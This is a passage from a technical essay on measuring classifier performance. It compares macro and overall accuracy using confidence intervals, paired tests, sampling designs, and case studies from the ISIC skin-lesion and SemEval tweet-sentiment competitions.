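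This affects how much data a developer needs. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give a formula for the number of items needed to show that a classifier beats a fixed benchmark:

N ≈ (z_{1−α} + z_{1−β})² V/δ²

V is the squared standard error multiplied by the number of items, δ is the true margin over the benchmark, and the two z values set the risks of a false alarm and of a missed improvement. With the common choices of 5% and 20% for these risks, the squared bracket is about 6.2. If the class mix stays the same and X's true score is five points above the benchmark, the developer needs about 225 items to show the improvement for overall accuracy and about 3,070 for macro accuracy.

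Overall accuracy is precise partly because it gives C a weight of only 2%, so its precision is a poor reason to prefer it when performance on C matters. Whichever average a paper reports, the evidence for X's recall on C is 4 correct answers out of 20, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.42.

### Comparing two systems on the same items

Y's macro accuracy of 0.767 has a standard error of 0.038. If X and Y had classified separate evaluation sets, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(0.035² + 0.038²) = 0.052. They classified the same items, though, so an unusually hard batch of Cs would have lowered both scores. A paired analysis takes this into account by looking at the items on which exactly one system is right. For class k, let b_k be the number that only Y gets right and c_k the number that only X gets right. The variance of the difference in recall is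 then:

[ (b_k + c_k)/n_k − ((b_k − c_k)/n_k)² ] / n_k

The two confusion matrices give b_k − c_k but not b_k and c_k separately. For example, Y is right on 14 Cs and X on 4, but the matrices don't show how many of X's 4 are among Y's 14. The standard error of the difference in macro accuracy is 0.041 if the overlap is as large as possible in every class, and 0.068 if it is as small as possible. Systems often fail on the same hard items, so the true figure is usually nearer 0.041, but calculating it requires the item-by-item predictions.

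Y's lead of 0.217 in macro accuracy is more than three standard errors even in the worst case. X's lead of 0.060 in overall accuracy is also more than three standard errors, because its standard error is between 0.011 and 0.016. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why the two averages rank X and Y in opposite orders.

Smaller gaps are much weaker evidence that one system is better. Suppose two systems give the same answers except on a few Cs, all of which one system gets right and the other gets wrong. If the systems were equally good, the probability that all m disagreements would favour the same one is 2 × (½)^m, which is 6.3% for five and 3.1% for six. To pass the usual 5% test, the better system therefore has to be right on at least six Cs that the other gets wrong, with no disagreements going the other way. Six Cs are worth 10 points of macro accuracy, so a five-point gap on this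 set could come from three items and be weak evidence of a real difference.

That calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard paired test for overall accuracy. The test counts every item equally, so it doesn't suit macro accuracy when there are several classes. *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification* uses McNemar's test for accuracy and a paired bootstrap for macro F1. It also tightens the significance threshold when making several comparisons, since each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

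A bootstrap simulates drawing new evaluation sets by resampling the existing one. For macro accuracy, it makes sense to resample within each class. A program draws 900 As at random from the 900 As, allowing repeats, then 80 Bs from the Bs and 20 Cs from the Cs, and calculates macro accuracy on the result. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. To compare two systems, the program scores both on the same drawn items and records the difference each time.

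### Classes with one item or none

Resampling within classes fails for a class with a single item. Every resample contains that same item, so the recall never changes and the class seems to add no uncertainty. The formula has the same fault, because R_k(1 − R_k) is zero whenever a recall is exactly 0 or 1. If a system missed all 20 Cs, its recall of zero would seem to have no uncertainty. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, warn that intervals that shrink to a point hide the uncertainty about cases missing from the sample.

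Resampling from the whole set at once can leave out a rare class entirely. If the set has one C, about 37% of resamples will have none, and if it has three, about 5% will. Recall on an empty class is 0/0, so the analyst has to drop the class or fill in a number. If the evaluation set had no Cs, X's macro accuracy would be 0.725 with the class dropped and 0.483 with its recall set to zero.

Carrillo, Brodersen and Castellanos (2014), in *Probabilistic performance evaluation for multiclass classification using the posterior balanced accuracy*, avoid both problems with a Bayesian method. They start by treating every recall between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k correct answers out of n, their estimate of a class's recall is a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and they combine these distributions across classes to get one for macro accuracy. The 95% interval for recall is 0.16 to 0.99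 for a class with one item, classified correctly, and 0.025 to 0.975 for an empty class. X's macro accuracy comes out at 0.559 with a standard deviation of 0.034, very close to the ordinary result. *Classifier uncertainty* similarly recommends replacing the point estimates in the confusion matrix with distributions.

The starting assumption has a large effect when many classes are tiny. If a system misclassifies the only test item in each of 100 classes, each recall still has an estimated mean of 1/3. The estimated macro accuracy is then 0.33, with an interval of about 0.29 to 0.38, even though the system got every item wrong. With that many tiny classes, a better starting assumption would put most of the probability near the chance level or near the recalls of similar classes.

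### Wrong labels in a rare class

A small rate of labelling mistakes in a common class can put many wrong items into a rare one. Suppose annotators mislabel 1% of the As as C. That adds 9 items to the 20 real Cs, so 31% of the items labelled C are really As. A perfect classifier would then have an overall accuracy of 0.991, but its recall on C would be 20/29 = 0.69 and its macro accuracy 0.897. Mislabelling 1% of the Cs as A would move only 0.2 items on average.

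If the 9 mislabelled items are typical As, Y's measured recall on C falls from 0.70 to about 0.50, and its macro accuracy falls from 0.767 to 0.699. X's macro accuracy falls only from 0.550 to 0.530, because its recall on C was already low. Y's lead in macro accuracy shrinks from 0.217 to 0.169, while both systems' overall accuracy drops by less than one percentage point.

Mislabelled items may not be typical, though. Annotators are more likely to mistake an A for a C if it looks like a C, and the classifier may make the same mistake. X labelled 10 As as C. If the 9 mislabelled items were among them, its measured recall on C would rise from 0.20 to 0.45. Wrong labels can therefore raise or lower the score, and a larger sample with the same faulty labels wouldn't correct the error.

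Checking the labels takes fairly little work. An expert can re-examine every item that the annotators or either classifier assigned to C, which here is at most 112 of the 1,000. This will miss any real C that the annotators and both classifiers took for something else. Re-examining only the items on which one system disagrees with the labels would unfairly favour that system, because the check could overturn its errors but not its lucky successes.

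### How well the interval methods work

Most studies report no confidence interval for F1, according to *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023). Researchers usually test a method for computing these intervals by its coverage, the share of simulated samples in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues derived large-sample intervals for the multi-class scores in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (2021). Micro-averaged F1 equals overall accuracy when each item has one true class and gets one label. They generated a million evaluation sets for each setting. In one setting, three classes made up 80%, 10% and 10% of the items, with recalls of 80%, 40% and 40%.

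| Items in the evaluation set | Items expected in each rare class | Coverage for overall accuracy | Coverage for macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 2.5 | 92.1% | 79.0% |
| 50 | 5 | 94.1% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 93.7% | 91.4% |
| 500 | 50 | 94.7% | 94.4% |

With three equal classes, the macro F1 intervals already had 93.5% coverage at 50 items. This suggests that the number of items in the rarest classes matters more than the total.

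André and colleagues tested macro accuracy, which they call balanced accuracy, on predictions from 19 trained models on each of 12 medical imaging tasks. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs, treated it as the truth, and drew up to 10,000 samples of each size from it. With the percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled scores, overall accuracy reached about 94% coverage with around 50 items, while macro accuracy needed three times as many. For the typical model and task, an interval 0.05 wide for macro accuracy required about 1,000 items.

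They attribute the difference to pooling, since a micro average over d classes uses n × d item-class pairs. That explanation seems weak, because the pairs from one item aren't independent and overall accuracy is still computed from n right-or-wrong answers. The small n_k in the formula for macro accuracy is a simpler explanation. It also fits their results at 50 items, where 18 of the 23 cases with unusually poor coverage for macro accuracy came from imbalanced datasets, as did all such cases for overall accuracy. They found the percentile bootstrap the most robust of the three versions they compared, and recommend against relying on the different version that SciPy, a widely used Python library, uses by default.

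Both studies assume that test items are independent, but often they are not. A hospital may take many scans of one patient, and a sleep study divides each night into hundreds of short recordings. Hong and colleagues simulated such data with 50 to 200 people, each contributing 100 to 300 observations, and repeated each setting 2,000 times. They compared the usual confidence interval with a cluster-robust one, which estimates the variance from differences between people rather than between observations.

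When all of a person's observations were strongly and equally correlated, the usual 95% intervals for macro F1 and overall accuracy contained the true value only 28% to 45% of the time, compared with 91% to 95% for cluster-robust intervals. When the correlation weakened between observations further apart, the usual intervals contained the true value 85% to 93% of the time.

Even the cluster-robust method did poorly on rare classes. With 1% of observations positive and strong constant correlation, its intervals contained the true F1 41% to 47% of the time with 25 people and 80% to 82% with 200. Those 200 people supplied about 40,000 observations, about 400 of them positive.

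An example with real data uses smartphone sensor readings from people doing six activities. A small model scored 0.774 on macro F1 for 25 people it hadn't seen, against an illustrative benchmark of 0.755. With the usual method, the standard error was 0.004 and the model clearly passed (p < 0.001). With the cluster-robust method, the standard error was 0.020 and the model did not pass (p = 0.18). The usual method in effect overstated the amount of information in the data by a factor of about 25.

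The sleep study that Takahashi and colleagues use as their example probably has the same problem. It covers about 59,000 half-minute recordings from 62 people, and their interval for the best system's macro F1 is 0.801 to 0.809. Baygin and colleagues advise counting the units that will be new when the system is used, so for a claim about new people, 600 brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 units. By that standard the sleep study has 62 units, and the interval should be wider. A bootstrap for such data should resample people rather than individual recordings. Likewise, 20 Cs from three patients are closer to three pieces of evidence than to 20.

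### Collecting rare examples on purpose

Macro accuracy is noisy here because the evaluation set has few examples of class C, and a researcher can often reduce the noise by collecting more of them. Each class's recall depends only on that class's examples, so the researcher can choose how many of each class to include, measure the recalls, and then weight them to get either macro or frequency-weighted accuracy.

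The best way to split a fixed labelling budget across classes differs between the two averages. If the score is Σ w_k R_k, its variance is Σ w_k² R_k(1 − R_k)/n_k. For a fixed total, this is smallest when n_k is proportional to w_k √(R_k(1 − R_k)), which survey statisticians call Neyman allocation. The table applies it to X with 1,000 labels.

| How the labels are split | A | B | C | Standard error, macro accuracy | Standard error, overall accuracy |
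| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to prevalence | 900 | 80 | 20 | 0.035 | 0.008 |
| Best for overall accuracy | 803 | 164 | 33 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| Compromise | 600 | 200 | 200 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Equal numbers | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Best for macro accuracy | 195 | 447 | 358 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

(The top right figure is 0.008 rather than 0.010 because the class sizes are now fixed in advance, which removes the chance variation in the class mix.)

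The compromise more than halves the error of macro accuracy and barely changes that of overall accuracy. To get an interval 0.05 wide for X's macro accuracy, a researcher would need about 7,600 items at the original class mix but about 850 at the best split. The best split depends on the recalls, which a small pilot can estimate before the evaluation. Without a pilot, the safe assumption is that every recall is 0.5, which gives every class the same number of items for macro accuracy and a number proportional to its frequency for overall accuracy.

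Re-weighting to overall accuracy also requires the true prevalences, which an enriched set doesn't provide. If C actually made up 4% of items and A 88%, X's overall accuracy would be 0.884 rather than 0.899, a larger change than the standard error. Precision and F1 also depend on how many negatives the researcher collects. In an example from *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, a classifier has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6 on 20 positive items, so it wrongly flags 12 negatives. That is 40% of the negatives if there are 30 but 9% if there are 130, so the classifier is much better in the second case even though its F1 is the same.

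Finding the extra Cs is harder, because nobody knows which items are Cs until someone has labelled them. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 358 by random sampling would take about 17,900 labels. Researchers therefore use a quick screen, such as a keyword search or another model's score. This can bias the result, because the Cs a screen finds are often the easy ones. If the screen is the classifier under test, the Cs it misses never enter the evaluation set, and its recall looks far too high.

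The remedy is to label a random sample of the items that the screen rejects and give each of them more weight. Suppose a pool of 10,000 items has 200 Cs, and a screen flags 500 items that include 150 of them. The researcher labels all 500, plus one in ten of the other 9,500, which should turn up about 5 of the remaining 50 Cs. If the classifier is right on 120 of the 150 and 1 of the 5, its unweighted recall is 121/155 = 0.78. Counting each of the 5 ten times gives (120 + 10)/(150 + 50) = 0.65, a fair estimate for the whole pool. Each of those five items now moves the recall by five points, so it's worth devoting more of the labeling to rejected items if the screen misses many Cs.

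## Competitions scored both ways

Classifiers X and Y swap ranks when the average changes, but they are invented examples. Competitions show whether real systems do the same. Dozens of teams train systems for one task, and the organisers score them all on one test set with hidden labels, using a rule announced in advance. Published papers rarely allow such a clean comparison, because each tends to have its own test data and a researcher can pick the metric after seeing the results. When competition organisers also release a second metric, or the recall of each class, anyone can re-rank the entries.

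Teams build their entries to suit the announced metric, so re-ranking them only shows how those entries compare on another metric. If that metric had been announced instead, the winner might have been a system that nobody submitted. A leaderboard also can't show which ranking serves users better, because that depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common each class is in the intended use, and competitions usually specify neither.

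### Skin lesions in seven classes

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains a public archive of dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin lesions) and runs contests based on it. One task in 2018 was to sort images into seven diagnoses. The organisers scored 141 submissions on 1,512 test images (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019, *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018*).

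The organisers ranked the entries by macro accuracy, which they called balanced accuracy. Codella and colleagues explain that each disease's share of the dataset may not match its share in practice, and that melanomas in particular are over-represented. ISIC gives a second reason in the contest rules. Earlier contests had focused on whether a lesion needs a biopsy, but this one was about naming the specific disease, and ISIC considered a score balanced across the seven classes closer to how one would evaluate a dermatologist.

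The first reason is a fair objection to overall accuracy, but macro accuracy makes the over-representation of cancers worse. Melanomas are 11% of the test images but get 14% of the weight in a seven-class macro average. The three malignant or precancerous classes, melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, are together 20% of the images but get 43% of the weight. Correcting only for the excess of cancers would mean shifting weight towards ordinary moles.

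One of the organisers posted preliminary recalls for each class in an ISIC forum thread, *Results announcement*, and these imply the test counts below. The training counts come from *Deep Learning based Novel Cascaded Approach for Skin Lesion Analysis* (Innani, 2023).

| Class | Training images | Test images | Share of test set | Recall, 1st place | Recall, 4th place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
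| Mole (melanocytic nevus) | 6,705 | 909 | 60.1% | 0.845 | 0.928 |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 217 | 14.4% | 0.829 | 0.885 |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | 171 | 11.3% | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 93 | 6.2% | 0.925 | 0.839 |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 | 44 | 2.9% | 0.932 | 0.727 |
| Actinic keratosis | 327 | 43 | 2.8% | 0.837 | 0.884 |
| Vascular lesion | 142 | 35 | 2.3% | 1.000 | 0.914 |

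MetaOptima, a company, won with a macro accuracy of 0.885 and an overall accuracy of 0.851. DAISYLab, a Hamburg group, placed fourth with a macro accuracy of 0.856 and an overall accuracy of 0.896. That was the highest overall accuracy in the top five, and probably in the whole field. The next highest in the forum list was about 0.890, from the entry ranked seventh on macro accuracy.

DAISYLab's system gave 68 more correct answers than MetaOptima's. It recognised 76 more moles and 12 more benign keratoses, but fewer images in most of the small classes. Its largest loss in macro accuracy came from recognising nine fewer dermatofibromas, which are harmless skin nodules. Those nine images lowered its macro accuracy by 2.9 points relative to MetaOptima's. MetaOptima's overall lead is also 2.9 points, because the differences in the other six classes almost exactly cancel out.

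Nine images are weak evidence for a ranking. If we cautiously treat the two sets of answers as independent, MetaOptima's lead in macro accuracy is about one and a half standard errors, while DAISYLab's lead in overall accuracy is more than three. ISIC's *Challenge 2018* page lists only 1,223 lesions for the 1,512 images, so some images show the same lesion, and the uncertainty is a little larger than it would be with 1,512 separate lesions.

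MetaOptima's system recognised 141 of the 171 melanomas and DAISYLab's 139, but MetaOptima's raised 92 false alarms for melanoma and DAISYLab's 62. Across the three malignant or precancerous classes, MetaOptima's system classified 263 cases correctly and DAISYLab's 255. Across the four benign classes, DAISYLab's was right 76 more times. If errors within each group are equally bad, MetaOptima's system is the better choice for a clinic only when an error on a malignant or precancerous lesion is more than 9.5 times as bad as an error on a benign one. That is quite believable for cancer, although this calculation treats mistaking a carcinoma for a melanoma and mistaking it for a mole as equally bad.

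The two rankings diverge more lower down the list. About twenty entries had a higher overall accuracy than the winner. Another entry found the most melanomas, 150 of the 171, and raised about 530 false alarms. Its macro accuracy was a respectable 0.703, but its overall accuracy was 0.590, slightly lower than the 0.601 from calling every image a mole.

Two of the weakest entries had macro accuracies of 0.145 and 0.137, about what guessing would score with seven classes, and neither had learned anything useful. Their overall accuracies were far apart, at 0.586 and 0.043, because the first system called nearly everything a mole and the second almost never recognised one.

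Teams also tuned their entries to the metric. One group submitted a model with and without adjusted thresholds for five of the classes. The adjusted version scored 1.3 points higher on macro accuracy and about 5 points lower on overall accuracy.

### Does overall accuracy reward fitting the class mix?

Codella and colleagues also argue that macro accuracy is critical for finding the best unbiased classifier, because overall accuracy favours one that has overfitted to an arbitrary class mix. The contest design allows a rough test of this. Of the test images, 1,196 came from the two institutions, in Austria and Australia, that supplied the training data. The other 316 came from institutions in Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina that supplied none. If a system's overall accuracy depends on having learned patterns specific to the training institutions, its advantage should shrink on images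 from the new ones.

| Official place | Overall accuracy, familiar sources | Overall accuracy, new sources | Macro accuracy, familiar sources | Macro accuracy, new sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (MetaOptima) | 0.841 | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.925 |
| 2 (MetaOptima) | 0.842 | 0.880 | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| 3 (MetaOptima) | 0.820 | 0.854 | 0.875 | 0.894 |
| 4 (DAISYLab) | 0.907 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.866 |
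| 5 (Sun Yat-sen University) | 0.894 | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.864 |

DAISYLab led the winner by 6.6 points of overall accuracy on the familiar sources and trailed it by 3.2 points on the new ones. On the new sources, the five entries ranked in the same order by both averages, apart from a tie for third place. Choosing a system by overall accuracy on the familiar sources would have meant choosing DAISYLab's, which placed no better than joint third on the new ones. Macro accuracy on the familiar sources would have narrowed the choice to the three MetaOptima entries, which took the top places on the new ones.

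This weakly supports the organisers. The winner's lead on the new sources is about 10 images out of 316. The five entries come from only three teams, so they provide closer to two comparisons than ten. They are also the top five by macro accuracy on a test set that includes the new images, which slightly favours macro accuracy.

It is also unclear how much of the reversal comes from the class mix. If the new sources differed only in having fewer moles, DAISYLab's system, which is strongest on moles, would lose overall accuracy but not macro accuracy. That is roughly what happened, since its overall accuracy fell by 5.3 points and its macro accuracy rose by 1.2. But the winner's macro accuracy rose by 5 points, which a change in class mix can't cause, so its recalls must have been higher on the new images.

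The recalls in the first table lead to the same conclusion. With the other six classes in their usual proportions to one another, MetaOptima's winning system would overtake DAISYLab's on overall accuracy only if moles made up less than about 14% of the images. A share that low seems unlikely, so the new images were probably also easier for MetaOptima's system in some other way. The rules allowed teams to add their own dermoscopic images if they disclosed it, and a team whose extra images resembled those from the new clinics would have had an advantage under either average.

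Codella and colleagues also used macro accuracy to compare all submissions across the two groups of sources. Most did worse on the new institutions, though the top performers did not. Some entries with similar scores on the whole test set differed widely in how well they generalized to the new institutions.

### A class that no team could train on

For the 2019 contest, ISIC (2019) provided 25,331 training images in eight categories and announced that the test set would contain a ninth, for anything else, which had no training images. It turned out to consist of conditions such as scars, eczema, psoriasis and infections. ISIC first defines the score as the category accuracies "weighted by the category prevalence", which sounds like overall accuracy, but its formula is the plain mean of the recalls. The unseen class therefore counted for a ninth of the score, as much as melanoma.

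Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, analysed the results on 8,238 test images. Across all submissions, the median recall was 0.84 on moles, 0.65 on melanomas and 0.01 on the unseen class. DAISYLab, which had placed fourth the year before, won with a macro accuracy of 0.636. The team had collected extra pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts to stand in for the unknown conditions, but the top algorithm still recognised only 1.6% of the unseen-class images.

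The winner's recall was 0.016 on the unseen class and averaged 0.636 over all nine classes, so its average on the other eight must have been about 0.71. The unseen class therefore lowered its score by nearly 8 points. A system that matched the winner on the other eight classes and recognised every unseen-class image would have scored about 0.745. That is a gain of 11 points, as large as the gap between first and sixteenth place on ISIC's leaderboard of 64 teams.

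The typical entry lost a similar amount. On images from a Barcelona hospital, the median macro accuracy was 0.42 with the unseen class and 0.49 without it. On the Vienna images, which came from the collection behind the 2018 contest, the median was 0.68. Most of the fall from 0.68 to 0.42 therefore occurred because the Barcelona images were harder even for the eight trained diagnoses. Combalia and colleagues consider the Barcelona images closer to clinical reality.

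The unseen class was probably not marginal, so equal weights are unlikely to have exaggerated its importance. Combalia and colleagues also tested 18 dermatologists on sets of 30 images designed to reflect the mix of the test set, and aimed to include five unseen-class images in each. That suggests the class made up about a sixth of the test images. If so, overall accuracy would have given it more weight than macro accuracy did, and the organisers' choice of macro accuracy made the failure look slightly smaller.

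The kind of mistake also matters more to a patient than the number of mistakes. The top 25 algorithms recognised on average 11% of the unseen-class images, the same as picking one of nine labels at random. They classified 47.1% as malignant: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. They labelled 44% of scars as basal cell carcinoma, probably because both are pink, and 31% of normal skin variations, such as dark patches, as melanoma. Most of the unseen-class lesions were benign, so a clinic that acted on the labels would have done many unnecessary biopsies.

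Neither average reflects any of this, because both ignore which wrong label an item receives. The scores would be the same if the classifier had made the harmless mistake of putting the same images into a benign class.

The algorithms used the ninth label, but it carried little information. The top 25 applied it to 11% of the images that belonged under it, and also to 8% of the squamous cell carcinomas and 7% of the actinic keratoses. The third-placed team may not have used it at all, since its entry's name includes the words "ood threshold 100%", where "ood" usually stands for out of distribution. That would be a sensible way to raise macro accuracy, because wrongly applying the label to an image from a rare trained class lowers the score far more than correctly applying it to an image from a common unseen class raises it.

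The dermatologists recognised 26% of the unseen-class images and the algorithms on average 6%. The algorithms did better on most trained classes. For example, the top three recognised 91% of basal cell carcinomas and 76% of moles, compared with 70% and 56% for the dermatologists. Comparing them only on the eight trained classes would have favoured the algorithms and left out the class where they did worst.

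In 2019, the top 25 algorithms recognised 99% of the moles from one of the Vienna image sources and none of its melanomas, which bears on the earlier argument about learning a class mix. Combalia and colleagues think the likely reason is that the proportions of moles and melanomas differ between sources. If so, the algorithms had learned to recognise the source and predict its usual diagnosis. The melanoma result probably rests on very few images, though, since all 25 algorithms classified every one of those melanomas as a mole.

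### Tweet sentiment in three classes

SemEval is an annual series of language-processing competitions. The earlier example of a winner with higher macro than overall accuracy comes from its 2017 tweet task, in which teams labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The English version had 38 teams. The test set had 12,284 tweets, of which 5,937 were neutral (48%), 3,972 negative (32%) and 2,375 positive (19%).

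*SemEval-2017 Task 4* (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2019) replaced its main metric, an average F1 over the positive and negative classes, with macro recall to make the score robust to uneven classes. Always answering "neutral" gives an overall accuracy of 0.483 on this test set but a macro recall of one third. Macro recall also stays the same when the names of the positive and negative classes are swapped, unlike the F1 of a single class.

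The change in class balance between the training and test data is another argument for macro recall. Positive tweets outnumbered negative ones by 2.5 to 1 in the training set, but negatives outnumbered positives by 1.7 to 1 in the test set, which the organisers collected later and on different topics. Neither mix is clearly the one users will meet, and a system that had learned the training mix would have predicted positive too often on the test.

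Opitz found few task papers with a well-argued metric, but he thinks these organisers chose theirs with care. His re-scoring still produces different winners. The table shows the eight best systems in the official order, with scores as percentages. Opitz numbers the three recalls without naming the classes, but only one way of matching them to the classes fits the class counts and the published accuracies.

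| System | Macro accuracy | Overall accuracy | Macro F1 | Recall, negative | Recall, neutral | Recall, positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DataStories (joint 1st) | 68.1 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 82.9 | 51.2 | 70.2 |
| BB_twtr (joint 1st) | 68.1 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 87.8 | 51.4 | 65.2 |
| LIA | 67.6 | 66.1 | 66.0 | 81.7 | 56.0 | 65.2 |
| Senti17 | 67.4 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 80.3 | 54.2 | 67.6 |
| NNEMBs (5th) | 66.9 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 64.0 | 66.8 |
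| Tweester | 65.9 | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.5 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| INGEOTEC | 64.9 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 77.4 | 53.9 | 63.5 |
| SiTAKA | 64.5 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 65.3 | 63.6 | 64.5 |

NNEMBs, in fifth place, had the highest overall accuracy of all 38 entries. It also had the most even recalls among the top seven, with 5.8 points between the best and the worst, compared with 36.4 for BB_twtr. SiTAKA, outside the top seven, had more even recalls but a lower average. BB_twtr, LIA and NNEMBs tie on macro F1. BB_twtr ranks first on Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which both adjust accuracy for chance agreement. NNEMBs ranks first on the harmonic mean of the recalls, which stays close to the lowest recall, with 66.8 against 65.4 for DataStories and 65.0 for BB_twtr.

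DataStories scored 1.2 points higher than NNEMBs on macro accuracy and 1.3 points lower on overall accuracy. Each gap is about two standard errors if the two sets of answers are independent. BB_twtr scored only 0.6 points below NNEMBs on overall accuracy, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Opitz suggests that someone who is very unsure of the class mix may prefer NNEMBs. That makes sense if the goal is to avoid the worst case. If the recalls hold, NNEMBs will be right between 64% and 70% of the time on any mix of tweets, while DataStories could be right anywhere between 51% and 83% of the time. But if every mix is equally plausible, macro accuracy is the expected score, and DataStories is ahead by 1.2 points.

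Someone who knows roughly how common each class will be can do better than following either rule. DataStories' recall is 13.1 points higher than NNEMBs' on negative tweets, 3.4 points higher on positive ones and 12.8 points lower on neutral ones. If positives and negatives are equally common, DataStories gets more tweets right only when fewer than about 39% are neutral. Neutral tweets made up 45% of the training data and 48% of the test data, so NNEMBs gets more tweets right on both mixes.

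### How closely the rankings agree

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. In the tweet task, the correlation between the ranking by macro accuracy and the ranking by overall accuracy is about 0.88 across all 38 entries, but about −0.6 among the top five. Among the top five in the 2018 skin contest, it is −0.5.

Both negative figures have the same explanation. Across a whole field, some systems are much better than others and rank higher on any sensible measure. The top few have nearly equal macro accuracies, so the order of their overall accuracies depends mostly on how much each system favours the most common class. A high correlation across a leaderboard therefore doesn't show that both measures would pick the same winner.

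A single system's rank can also change a lot even when the two rankings correlate highly. UCSC-NLP was tenth on macro accuracy, with 0.642, and thirtieth on overall accuracy, with 0.565. Given both scores, it must have recognised about 22% to 45% of the neutral tweets, the largest class. Opitz also ranked the systems by their recall on each class. The ranking by neutral recall correlates at most 0.14 with the ranking by any other metric he tried, even though neutral tweets are almost half of the test set.

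The same competition had two other English classification tasks, which show how agreement between the two metrics changes with the class mix. In one, teams classified tweets as positive or negative towards a given topic, and 60% were negative and 40% positive. The organisers computed each metric for each topic and averaged the results over 125 topics. In the published scores of the 23 entries, macro and overall accuracy have a correlation of about 0.97 and give the same top four in the same order.

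The other task used a five-point scale from highly negative to highly positive. Only 1.4% of the test tweets were highly negative and 1.1% highly positive, while half were neutral. Since the classes have an order, Rosenthal and colleagues scored entries by the average distance between the predicted and the true point on the scale. The main metric gave each class equal weight, and a second metric gave each tweet equal weight. The correlation between the two rankings of the 15 entries is only about 0.15.

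BB_twtr won this task on the official measure, which counts each class equally, with an average error of 0.481. It was sixth when each tweet counts equally, with 0.554. Always answering "neutral" gives an error of 0.525 on the second measure, better than BB_twtr and all but two of the 15 entries, but 1.200 on the official one, more than twice BB_twtr's error. OMAM tied for tenth on the official measure and was first on the other. These figures aren't accuracies, and the five-point task differs from the two-class task in more than its class mix, so uneven classes can't explain the whole drop from 0.97 to 0.15. They probably explain a meaningful part of it, though, because two classes that together hold 2.5% of the tweets supply 40% of the official score.

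Rankings can also influence which research gets attention. Opitz counted Google Scholar citations for the eight best systems in the three-class task. DataStories had 555, BB_twtr had 271, and none of the other six had more than 30. NNEMBs, which would have won on overall accuracy, had 23. DataStories and BB_twtr tied for first on the official metric, and BB_twtr was better on most of the others, but the organisers' results table lists DataStories first. Opitz treats citations as a very coarse measure of popularity and only speculates that the order of listing mattered. A team that released useful code or data would attract citations wherever it finished. Still, the citation gap between the joint winners and the rest is large, given that the systems were within about four points of each other on every average in the table.

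## Training experiments: what happens when a classifier is tuned to one average

The leading systems in the skin-lesion and tweet contests differed mostly in how strongly they favoured the most common class, which developers can largely control. Most classifiers give each item a probability for every class, and a separate decision rule turns those probabilities into a label. The best rule for overall accuracy is not the best for macro accuracy, so a developer can get two very different accuracy figures from one trained model.

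### The best decision rule for each average

Let P_k be the probability that an item belongs to class k, and let p_k be that class's share of the items. Overall accuracy gives every right answer the same credit, so the best label is the class with the largest P_k. Macro accuracy gives a right answer in class k credit proportional to 1/p_k, so the expected credit for choosing k is proportional to P_k/p_k, and the best label is the class with the largest such ratio. Gosztolya and Busa-Fekete (2018), in *Posterior Calibration for Multi-Class Paralinguistic Classification*, derive this rule for speech classification. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, apply it to image classifiers with many rare classes.

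Suppose classes A, B and C have shares of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the classifier gives one item probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The rule for overall accuracy picks the class with the highest probability, so it labels the item A. The rule for macro accuracy picks the class with the highest ratio of probability to share. The ratios are 0.78, 2.50 and 5.00, so it labels the item C. That label will be wrong for nine in ten items like this one, but macro accuracy counts one correct C as much as 45 correct As.

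The ratio measures how much the item's features have changed each class's probability from its starting share. Here they raised C from 2% to 10% and lowered A from 90% to 70%. With only two classes, the rule is to label an item as the rare class whenever the rare class's probability exceeds its share. For a class with a 5% share, the threshold is 5% instead of the usual 50%.

The ratio uses class shares from the training data because the probabilities already reflect that mix, and dividing by the shares removes its effect. To maximise overall accuracy on a different mix, a developer multiplies each ratio by the class's target share. At a target mix of 60/25/15, the products for the example item are 0.47, 0.63 and 0.75, so C is also the best label for overall accuracy.

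### Balancing the classes during training

A developer can also change the training instead of the decision rule. If every class counts equally in training, the model learns the probabilities that would hold if the classes were equally common. Picking the class with the highest of these probabilities is the same as picking the class with the highest ratio of original probability to frequency.

Speech researchers tried this on a large scale in a 2009 competition, which Schuller, Steidl and Batliner (2009) describe in *The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge*. The recordings are of 51 German children talking to a robot dog that seemed to obey them but was controlled by a hidden operator. Five annotators labelled the emotion of each word, and the organisers combined these labels into one for each short stretch of speech. Classifiers were trained on data from one school and tested on data from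 another.

| Class | Training recordings | Test recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 5,590 | 5,377 |
| Emphatic | 2,093 | 1,508 |
| Anger | 881 | 611 |
| Rest | 721 | 546 |
| Positive | 674 | 215 |
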